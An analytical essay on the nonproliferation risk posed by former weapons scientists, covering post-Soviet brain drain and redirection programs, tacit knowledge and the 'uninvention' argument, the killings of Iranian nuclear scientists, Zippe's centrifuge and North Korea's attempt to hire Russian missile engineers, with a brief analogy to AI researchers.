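# Weapons scientists as latent capability, and programs to redirect them

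## Why the people matter after a weapons program ends

Weapons scientists are the scientists, engineers and technicians who have worked directly on nuclear, chemical, biological or long-range missile programs. A state that ends such a program can scrap the weapons and close the plants, but its former staff still know how to do the work and could do it again for the same government or another. After 1991 Western governments spent money to prevent that, especially in the former Soviet Union. The Nunn–Lugar program provided US aid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists.

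Restraint is a state's decision, voluntary or forced, to stop or give up a weapons program. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them. Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work under sanctions and inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical programs in 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a summary of a 2014 workshop in Washington, Pilat counts all three as nuclear reversals, but also records one participant's view that the process was often murky and "ultimately reversible".

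### What a state keeps

A state that ends its weapons program can later reverse that decision because it keeps latent capability, which is the ability of a state without a weapon to build one or to rebuild a program. States that never had a program can also have considerable latent capability. The workshop's participants widely credited Japan with a large latent nuclear capability because of its fuel cycle, delivery systems and experts.

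Latent capability has four parts: material, such as plutonium, highly enriched uranium or pathogen cultures; equipment, such as centrifuges or missile test stands; documents, meaning designs, test data and laboratory notes; and people.

Governments can keep an inventory of warheads and nuclear material. In January 1992 Cochran and Paine (1992), analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group, told a Senate committee that the former Soviet Union held about 27,000 warheads and 700 to 1,000 tons of weapons-usable plutonium and enriched uranium. They proposed that the nuclear powers exchange serial numbers and locations for every warhead, update the list every six months, and tag the warheads awaiting dismantlement. Inventories can be inaccurate in practice, but money and inspectors can correct that. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*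 (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that the Soviet authorities had guarded the doors of their facilities but never kept accurate accounts of what was inside.

Equipment is bulky, and inspectors can seal it, ship it out or blow it up. Some of it is hard to hide. Enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes, although the later work of turning the material into a weapon can fit in a small laboratory. A state can burn its documents and still be unable to prove that no copy survives, but anyone who finds a copy can destroy it.

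Knowledge cannot be dismantled like a warhead or a centrifuge, as Agahi (2026) points out in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* Part of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Successive scandals led governments to tighten export controls and inspections of nuclear material, but an article from the Acronym Institute observed that almost no comparable multilateral controls had developed for expertise.

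A government can try to eliminate another country's expertise by killing its experts. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, says that this failed in Iran and that students of the professors killed now work as engineers in their place (Kondratyeva, *Military Strikes Will Not Destroy Iran's Atomic Industry*, a 2026 report for the Russian outlet Vesti). Eslami has a strong motive to say this. The former intelligence and security officials in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) do not, but they also judged that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild after the strikes, along with enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges.

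Expertise is also very hard to measure. Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* reviews political scientists' attempts to do so. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study could not directly judge whether a country had enough skilled nuclear engineers to build a bomb, so Meyer checked whether it had run a research reactor for three years. For specialists in explosives and electronics, Meyer checked whether the country manufactured cars, or assembled them and also made radios and televisions. By these and other indicators, 34 states had the latent capability to build nuclear weapons in 1982, and Richard Stoll's update raised the number to 48 for 1992. A later dataset of the same kind placed Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

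Sagan's main criticism of these studies is that they gave little or no weight to fissile material, which is a reason not to put too much emphasis on people. A country with many physicists still cannot build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. South Africa still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international inspection in 2002, and that stockpile is a better indicator of how fast it could have rearmed than the number of engineers it had.

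Smallwood and Liimatainen, one of whom ran the American program for Iraqi weapons scientists, argue in *Securing WMD Expertise* that the materials for many chemical and biological weapons are so common that controlling expertise is the best hope of stopping the spread of these weapons. People with the right skills can also make new material to replace what inspectors took away. Even a country with its own uranium may lack the skill to enrich it.

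The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A state seeking nuclear weapons depends over months on the material it already holds, but over years it depends on having people who can produce more. For biological weapons, the people may be the main constraint from the start.

### Soviet weapons science in 1991–92

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its weapons scientists lost the state that had paid, housed and watched them. Many lived in closed cities such as Arzamas-16, home of a nuclear design laboratory. Guards and barbed wire surrounded the cities, but residents had better housing, food and health care than other Soviet citizens, according to the Nuclear Museum. Zinberg (1995) writes in *The Missing Link?*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that foreign travel was a reward for loyalty to the party, and that the KGB's man in the delegation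 was easy to pick out at scientific meetings abroad. Privilege and confinement had kept these scientists in place, and both broke down at about the same time.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) dates the decline in research funding from as early as 1985. By the mid-1990s many institutes received between a quarter and a half of their 1980 budgets, and Arzamas-16 reported that its state funding was about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, salaries rose from 25 percent of spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. The director thought the institute's budget had shrunk to a twentieth of its former value in real terms.

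Accounts of the period often give a researcher's pay as $100 a month, the usual estimate for a mid-level researcher when the National Research Council's committee visited in the mid-1990s. Cochran and Paine reported that in January 1992 a nuclear weapons expert earned under 1,000 rubles a month, or less than $10 at the exchange rate of the day. Exchange rates are a poor guide to what people could buy when a currency is collapsing, so local comparisons are more useful. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by June 1993 a holder of Russia's highest research degree earned less than a railroad conductor. Staff at the two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had just gone two months without pay and held protest rallies. The same study estimated in 1994 that a scientist needed $300 to $400 a month to live on.

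The number of people in this position depends on whom one counts. In Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, a minister distinguished people with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production from the much smaller group with access to the most sensitive information. Other estimates used different cutoffs.

| Source | Group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran and Paine | People able to design nuclear weapons | 1,000–2,000 |
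| Cochran and Paine | People with sensitive knowledge of plutonium and enrichment plants | 3,000–5,000 |
| Hansard | People with access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information | 2,000–3,000 |
| Hansard | People with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production | 10,000–15,000 |
| National Research Council | Core researchers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Russia only | 10,000–20,000 |
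| National Research Council | Others whose knowledge could interest hostile states | 40,000–50,000 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | All employees of the Russian nuclear complex | up to 1 million |

The last figure includes many people with no secrets to sell, but a count of designers alone is too narrow. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argue in a RAND Corporation briefing that skilled technicians, retirees and key administrative staff could also pass on sensitive information.

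Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the Senate in January 1992 that this "brain drain" worried the US government more than the loss of weapons or materials. Zinberg reports that a number of Western experts thought the danger exaggerated, and one anonymous reviewer called it misinformation spread by people who wanted subsidies for Soviet science. Skeptics could point to the lack of any substantiated case of a nuclear scientist defecting to a hostile country, and in 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that it knew of no confirmed transfer of nuclear expertise. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because successful recruitments stay hidden. But Parachini and colleagues, looking back a decade later, also judged that there had been few actual cases. They credit barriers and disincentives that are missing from a simple account of poor sellers and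 rich buyers.

### Four courses, and the risk in each

When a weapons program ends, the government can keep its scientists, redirect them, let the group break up, or release them and rely on secrecy law.

Retention means keeping experts in their country or institute, whatever work they do there. It directly addresses the fear that they will emigrate, but it leaves the weapons capability in place. Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq took retention especially far. As Smallwood and Liimatainen describe, it placed most of its weapons experts in a consortium of state companies, where they had rank, a salary and a civilian job title. One of these companies, which officially produced pesticides, still employed many of the country's known chemical weapons experts in 2003. The plan was to restart the chemical program once sanctions eased.

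The danger of retaining weapons scientists depends on who controls their expertise. Russia never gave up its nuclear weapons, so a bomb designer who stayed at Arzamas-16 posed no new danger, and Cochran and Paine could present keeping such people in Russia as the whole point of their proposal. In Iraq, retaining the scientists defeated the purpose of the inspections. Expertise also fades, though nobody can say with confidence how quickly. Participants in Pilat's workshop noted that skills, unlike spare parts, need exercise, and investigators who reached Iraq after the invasion found much of the expertise there out of date.

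Redirection means paying, hiring or retraining weapons scientists to do civilian work. It looked cheap in 1992, when Cochran and Paine estimated that a program for 7,000 Soviet nuclear experts would cost about $20 million a year, including $14 million for salaries of $2,000 each. But redirected scientists keep their weapons knowledge and may return to weapons work when the grant ends. The people who cause the most concern are also the hardest to place, because bomb design has no civilian counterpart. Smallwood and Liimatainen point out that redirection takes time to arrange, and that experts meanwhile lose patience and worry about feeding their families. In practice, redirection often includes retention. For example, a grant that pays a weapons designer to study lasers at the old institute changes the work but keeps the team together.

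Dispersal breaks up an expert team when its members emigrate, resettle or leave the field. A government may arrange it or merely allow it. Much of the Soviet dispersal was harmless or even beneficial. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (Shiltsev, 2025) describes an exodus to Europe and the United States, where many of the émigrés rose to lead research. Others stayed in Russia but changed jobs. Institute directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had gone into business there, and the Council judged that this had hurt Russian science more than emigration had.

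The risk comes from the few scientists who go somewhere else, and emigration totals are almost no help in measuring it. The totals are unreliable. One Russian ministry estimated that 90,000 scientists left the country in 1991, while a Russian statistical center counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the whole science sector. Even accurate totals would not settle the matter because, as Zinberg observes, if five experts go to work for Iran or Libya, it hardly matters whether 100 or 100,000 people emigrated.

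The remaining option is to let scientists go and enforce their duty of secrecy with travel controls and surveillance. This costs little and leaves them free to earn a living, but it works only as well as it is enforced, and in 1992 enforcement was failing. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* noted that year that the KGB's controls on the movement of military scientists had become lax. According to Zinberg, an agreement between the United States and the former Soviet states covered the whereabouts of only several hundred nuclear scientists.

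Experts can also sell their knowledge abroad without traveling. An article summarized by the Jamestown Foundation later in the 1990s described a scientist at the Dubna nuclear research center who solved problems by e-mail for the Iranian Academy of Sciences, for $300 to $500 each. According to the same article, Russian security services monitored 2,000 of the 150,000 scientists still in defense research. Keeping scientists in their home country does not prevent this kind of consulting.

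### The question about AI researchers

Artificial intelligence can be divided in a similar way. Compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply for training and running AI models, is the equipment. Trained models and published methods are more like documents, and are as easy to copy. The third part is the researchers, who know how to build the systems. If governments ever agreed to halt or slow some kind of AI development, they could count chips and inspect data centers, but they would still have to decide whether to keep the researchers where they are, disperse them or redirect them. The history of weapons scientists can help show whether that choice would matter more than limits on hardware, but only to the extent that AI capability depends on people as weapons capability does. AI may itself reduce that dependence in both fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons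 Proliferation* lists "cognitive substitutes for human expertise" among the tools that could shorten the path to a bomb.

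## What experts know that equipment and documents do not carry

Tacit knowledge is easiest to see when people have every document they need and still cannot do the work. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Yet only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the day, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure a cyclotron in Washington would work.

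Sometimes the missing knowledge is a small detail. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of their centrifuges still destroyed themselves because of a small habit of the technicians on the assembly line. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, and lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks in the process.

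Weeks are a short time, but a weapons program meets many such problems. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a program, but that the program will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Dennis also points out that the tacit knowledge in a field changes. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Equipment may likewise have replaced some of the skills that were rare in 1945.

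### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from this, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one. A government that wanted them back would still have the documents, but it would have to redo much of the original work. The two sociologists interviewed more than forty current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories, and compared these accounts with the history of other countries' programs. MacKenzie also presents the argument in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*.

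The first bomb builders badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at all, because he thought the rest would be easy once the nuclear material existed. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the surprises had come from engineering. This history shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but it does not quite show that the missing knowledge was tacit. As MacKenzie concedes, written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering might have filled the gap.

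In interviews, several weapons designers called their trade an art. One had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up, saying, "It's too dynamic." According to the interviews, a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and never more than eighty.

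Those designers also relied on other people. Younger ones took their results to senior ones for review, and one designer guessed that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test. The factories relied on the laboratories too. In the late 1980s they sent Livermore 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on some part mattered. Factory workers also learned to fill gaps in the specifications that the designers had never noticed. A country that hired one of these people would get only a small part of what the group could do.

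The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had a motive for stressing judgment, because many of them were fighting a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but answer that laboratory staff who favored a ban said the same about tacit knowledge. A harder problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with thin margins for error, and building a cruder weapon might require less judgment.

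For that reason the authors turn to programs that had to learn the work again. MacKenzie's chronology gives these times from the start of a program to its first test:

| Program | What it had from an earlier program | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | Nothing | 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 4 |
| Britain, 1947–52 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory | 5 |
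| France, 1955–60 | Physicists who had worked on nuclear material, but no weapon designers | 5 |
| China, about 1955–64 | Soviet training and some design data, but no experienced designers | about 9 |

Every one of these programs took longer than the original, although their staff knew from the start that a bomb was possible. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. The work eventually took many times that number. British planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952, the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

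Britain's place in the table fits the theory poorly. Its team included people who had done the work, yet it was slower than a Soviet team that had only papers. MacKenzie points to Britain's smaller resources and to other government bodies that would not release skilled staff, while Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority. This explanation is plausible, but it means that money and political will can outweigh experience. First tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of the theory.

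Two other cases seem to support the theory better, with reservations. Livermore opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two tests failed and it had no successful test until March 1955. But it had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are weaker evidence that documents are not enough. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

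Nearly all these countries were also building an industry to make their own nuclear material, and nobody can separate the time that took from the time the weapon took. MacKenzie therefore declines to estimate how long the design work took. The evidence supports the view that relearning is laborious, but it does not show how long a state that already had the material would need.

### What happens to skill when practice stops

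The best evidence that expert knowledge decays comes from a short, partial pause in US nuclear testing, which began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Designers from that period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in the computer models grew as some of the senior staff left, and that younger designers trusted their calculations most. Then a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how aging affected some weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. On this account, designers first lost their sense of when a calculation might be wrong, and people who lose that sense may not notice.

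After the United States stopped testing for good, its laboratories needed other ways to give weapons scientists practice. Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how they used new experiments and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to recruit and train another generation. Senior managers still said that the weapons' reliability ultimately rested on expert judgment. A rich state that wants to preserve its expertise can therefore slow the loss of it. Uninvention would require a long period in which a state did not want to preserve that expertise. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not say how long, but a ten-year apprenticeship suggests that the loss becomes serious when the last trained designers retire without successors.

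They also note two limits to their claim that matter for redirection. Later programs face much less doubt because they know a weapon is possible. Civilian nuclear power also teaches many of the same skills. South Africa's cooperation with foreign power programs, for example, made its nuclear engineers more competent in general, though it did not directly help its weapons program. A weapons scientist who moves to reactor work on a grant is therefore likely to stay in practice in part of the old trade. Leaving to run a shop is worse for the scientist but, if only the decay of skills is considered, better for nonproliferation.

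Tacit knowledge has been compared to friction because it slows rearmament. On this view, the delay gives inspectors and intelligence agencies time to notice, provided that governments also control nuclear material and give states reasons not to want the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) draws on the same tradition of research on science and technology to examine what irreversible disarmament could mean in practice.

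### Skilled staff who achieve little

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that documents and common materials are not enough even for biological weapons. The people who first made a process work have to pass their skills to the people who must repeat it, and whether this happens depends on how a program organizes and manages its staff. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book with the same main title, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet-era personnel, finds that developing biological weapons was slow and expensive and rarely met expectations, however much governments spent.

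Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to pass on. People cannot learn from colleagues they are not allowed to talk to, and a covert program has to restrict contact more than an open one. The 2012 article finds the same constraints in the small programs of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, as in the large state programs. Two programs with identical staff lists could therefore have very different capabilities, and an outsider counting experts would miss the difference.

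It is less certain how long these barriers will last. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's commentary on the book, disputes its optimism that progress in biotechnology will not drastically erode them. The history of PCR supports this objection, at least for single techniques, because a kit can replace a technician's manual skill. It is less clear that one can replace the management of a large project.

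Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* also focuses on management, arguing that many states' nuclear programs since the 1970s failed or stalled because their leaders ran them badly. Rulers in countries with weak institutions interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over competence, and scientists who might have done good work elsewhere lost the will or the freedom to do it. The political scientist John Mueller praised the book for showing that alarm about proliferation is "decidedly unjustified". That goes too far, since the argument gives little reason to expect a determined state that manages research well to fail.

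Iraq had no nuclear bomb by 1991, despite spending heavily since the mid-1970s. It had a relatively large technical workforce and ample computing power, and it bought specialized equipment from companies in several Western countries. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, but MacKenzie also reports the judgment that a "lack of skilled personnel" was the program's great weakness. Hymans emphasizes how Saddam Hussein's regime treated the people it had. A few dozen unemployed Soviet specialists could have changed the outcome if Iraq was short of experts, but they would probably have been wasted too if its managers were already wasting the experts they employed.

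### The case that the skill is no longer rare

Jenkins notes in a commentary on Kemp (2014) that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about how far technology controls can hold back the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp's paper, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is the most forceful recent attack on those controls. Kemp, a former science adviser at the US State Department, argues that nearly all states could now develop a basic 1960s-type gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

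Kemp's team studied the history of some twenty national centrifuge programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen of the countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". This was possible because the machine stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved, and tools and methods that were advanced in the 1950s were common by the 1980s. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, which makes it less likely that slow relearning will give outsiders time to react.

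In the 1960s, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper. The Soviet and British teams had also started with a design, and most of their years of work came afterwards.

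In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the one barrier a state still faces is knowing how to run a research and development program. Kemp adds that politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp and Hymans nearly agree on this point, since both think that the ability to organize technical people is scarcer than technical knowledge.

The remaining dispute is partly about different tasks. Kemp writes about enriching uranium with a simple machine, while MacKenzie and Spinardi write mostly about designing and building the weapon, so both could be right about their own subject. But they disagree about how fast the need for experienced people is shrinking, and that can be tested. If textbooks and purchased tools now provide most of the skill, newer programs should succeed with smaller teams, in less time and without veterans. If people still have to relearn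 the skill, programs with veterans should be clearly faster than similarly wealthy programs without them.

The record so far is ambiguous. Kemp's fourteen countries support the view that the skill is common, though some of them, such as Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial states. The slow programs that Hymans describes suggest it is scarce, but bad management or export controls could explain the delays instead. A fair comparison would require the staffing, budgets and start dates of secret programs, including abandoned ones, and outsiders have those details for very few countries.

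The answer affects what a redirection program can achieve. If Kemp is right about centrifuges, keeping an enrichment specialist in Russia denies a determined government little more than a shortcut, because it can train its own people, as Carrigan found successful programs had nearly always done. On MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, keeping the specialist at home may delay that government by years, at least on the parts of the work that no one can buy.

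### Losing scientists compared with losing buildings

These cases don't allow a direct comparison of people and equipment, because weapons programs rarely lose one without the other. German universities lost them separately, as the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings from 1940. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two events as a natural experiment.

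Some science departments lost a large share of their staff to the dismissals, while others lost nobody. Bombing also damaged some departments more than others. Neither depended on whether a department's research was already declining, so Waldinger could compare the scientific output of departments that were hit hard with that of departments that escaped, and treat the difference as the effect of the loss.

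Losing 10 percent of its human capital, meaning its scientists, reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. (A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another.) Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments that lost physical capital to bombing eventually caught up, but output remained lower in the long run at those that lost scientists. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging.

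Equipment may matter more than this suggests. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, summarizes a later study of scientists whose laboratories suffered explosions, fires or floods. Those who lost specialized equipment published substantially less, and the drop lasted. A bombed lecture hall is easy to replace, and a mathematician can work without one. Modern experimental science depends more on specialized equipment, as the laboratories in the disaster study did, and uranium enrichment depends on it even more.

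There are other reasons not to apply Waldinger's ratio to weapons work. University departments produce new results, and the best people produce a disproportionate share of them. The second or tenth country to build a weapon has to reproduce an old result, for which a competent team may do as well as a brilliant one. Publications also accumulate gradually, so a weakened department publishes less, but a weapons program has to cross a threshold. Losing a tenth of its staff might delay it by years or make no difference, depending on who they were. A weapons program also depends on nuclear material, and a university department has no equivalent constraint.

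Governments also respond differently. The regime that emptied the German departments had little wish to restore their former quality, whereas a state determined to have a weapon will pull engineers out of other industries to fill the gaps. It still seems likely that weapons programs, like the German departments, recover more slowly from losing experts than from losing buildings. A government with enough money can rebuild a hall in a few years, but it needs a working group of experts to train a new one.

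### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Iran is the closest case to a direct test of whether removing people sets back a weapons-relevant program. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers linked to the nuclear program. A fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a bomb and later led Iran's atomic energy organization. Iran blamed Israel for the attacks.

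Outsiders could see no slowdown in enrichment, and the number of installed centrifuges roughly doubled between 2010 and late 2013. That is poor evidence that the killings had no effect, since the program might have grown faster without them, and the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging centrifuges in the same period. But the four people killed were a small part of a large organization, and evidence from the American laboratories suggests that a loss of that size should cause local delays and leave the group able to train replacements.

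In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli officials regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons research. The clearest consequence was political. Agahi recounts that Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government, if sanctions relief did not come, to enrich uranium to 20 percent, expand its use of advanced centrifuges and cut back some international monitoring. The killing was not the only cause, since tension over sanctions had been building for two years. Even so, an assessment of such an operation has to count the enriched uranium Iran gained as well as any experience it lost with Fakhrizadeh.

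In the much larger attacks of June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists while Israeli and American forces struck the enrichment sites. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that the loss of senior scientists would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Nuclear experts answered that Iran had other scientists who could continue the work, though replacing the most experienced would take time. Agahi agrees with those experts because the scientific system that produced the scientists who were killed still exists.

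Zarka and the experts both expect a delay but disagree about its length. There is reason to think that 14 deaths at once did more harm than four spread over two years. If senior members of a weapons team pass their judgment on to junior ones, killing many of the senior members removes the people who review designs as well as those who produce them. The American figure of ten years to train a designer gives some idea of how long full replacement could take. Fear of further attacks may also have made the survivors more secretive, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests would slow the passing on of skills. These are inferences from other programs, and no public evidence shows how Iran's surviving teams have fared.

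A second, longer US-Israeli campaign in 2026 made the effect even harder to isolate. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported experts' view that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still hold enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. By September, attention had moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a site President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). In *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026), by the state broadcaster PressTV, an official agreed with Eslami, Iran's atomic energy chief, that attacks on facilities and scientists would not end the nuclear program.

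Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, has less reason to exaggerate Iran's capabilities. In a November 2026 interview in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), he said that the strikes had delayed the program significantly but that Iran kept the resources to rebuild it. The Hebrew version lists those resources as knowledge, manpower and a considerable part of the equipment, and adds that another strike might only delay the program further.

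Asculai also warned that, without inspections, nobody outside Iran can tell how much work is going on. International inspectors withdrew after the June 2025 attacks, so outsiders lack the evidence that would show how far the deaths set Iran back. The attackers hit scientists, buildings and machines together, so any delay would result from all three losses. The killings of 2010–12 and 2020 did not stop Iran from enriching more uranium than before. A delay is likely after the 2025 killings, but nobody has been able to credibly estimate how much of it came from losing the scientists.

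## How expertise has moved between states

A government that lacks experienced weapons scientists can try to use another country's instead of spending years training its own. Experts can emigrate, make short visits, advise from home or teach foreign students, and sometimes their own government sells their help. Emigrants can pass on the most because they work beside their new colleagues for years, but they are also the easiest to notice. An expert who answers questions by e-mail passes on less and may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

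### Gernot Zippe and the centrifuge

One of the best-documented transfers of expertise by a single person began in 1945, when the Soviets captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had served in the German air force. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), Zippe joined a group of more than 60 people in 1946 and ran its experiments on uranium centrifuges. The American wartime bomb project had also tried centrifuges but dropped them in 1944. Zippe's group got them to work, and in 1952 he moved to a Leningrad factory to develop them further with Soviet engineers.

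Soviet officials evidently expected returning Germans to take knowledge home and delayed their return so that it would be out of date. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years between when one large group stopped secret work and the first departures for Germany. Zippe spent his last two years in the Soviet Union in a transit camp in Kiev.

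The delay did little good. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, Zippe learned that Western centrifuge research was far behind what he had seen. The Soviets had not let him take any notes, but "I had it in my head," he recalled in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprint of a 2004 New York Times article. He then rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. Wellerstein writes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) that this work seems to have been unclassified, and that the progress reports, with diagrams and photographs, are still public.

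In 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to put centrifuge technology under secrecy controls, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. Zippe turned down an offer to become an American citizen and join the US nuclear establishment, and went to work in West German industry. In the 1970s Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations, adopted designs based on his. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who worked as a consultant at a Urenco plant, stole the designs for Pakistan's weapons program. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network with suppliers in several countries, including South Africa.

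The evidence for this transfer is very strong and includes Zippe's own account, his reports and a working machine. It is less clear whose knowledge he carried. Sinev, a Soviet engineer on the project, complained in a 1991 book that the German design had been impractical, that his own team had fixed it, and that Zippe took the credit. If that is true, Zippe took home his Soviet colleagues' knowledge as well as his own.

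His help probably saved other countries time, but they could have managed without it. Kemp's history of the centrifuge, which Wellerstein summarizes, found that the improvements used engineering older than the American bomb project. An early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

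### The missile designers stopped on their way to North Korea

North Korea tried to hire a whole team at once. In April 1991, a group of North Koreans approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a Russian physicist who had worked on missiles, at a conference in Beijing. They asked him to found an institute in their country and staff it with Russian engineers, according to *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018).

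The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, compiled mostly from press reports, describes what happened next. In February 1992 Rubtsov, posing as a government official, began recruiting in Miass, home of the Makeyev bureau, which designed submarine-launched missiles and was responsible for the Scud. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August ten of his recruits flew to North Korea to check that the offer was genuine. On October 15 police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport, and on November 5 they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64.

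Accounts of the arrests differ. Shuster reports that police detained about 60 people on October 15 alone. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a Washington Post story, dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and counts just over 60 people, including family members. Both accounts say that a large group from a single design bureau tried to leave together. By the time the police acted, at least ten specialists had already been to North Korea and back.

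The authorities kept the engineers at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then let them go home. Georgy Kunadze, then a deputy foreign minister, told Shuster that the scientists who traveled to North Korea were not breaking any Russian law, so "all we could do was reason with them." Kunadze also pressed the North Koreans to stop recruiting. According to press reports at the time, he threatened to suspend diplomatic relations and won a promise, but he later remembered only "some mild assurances".

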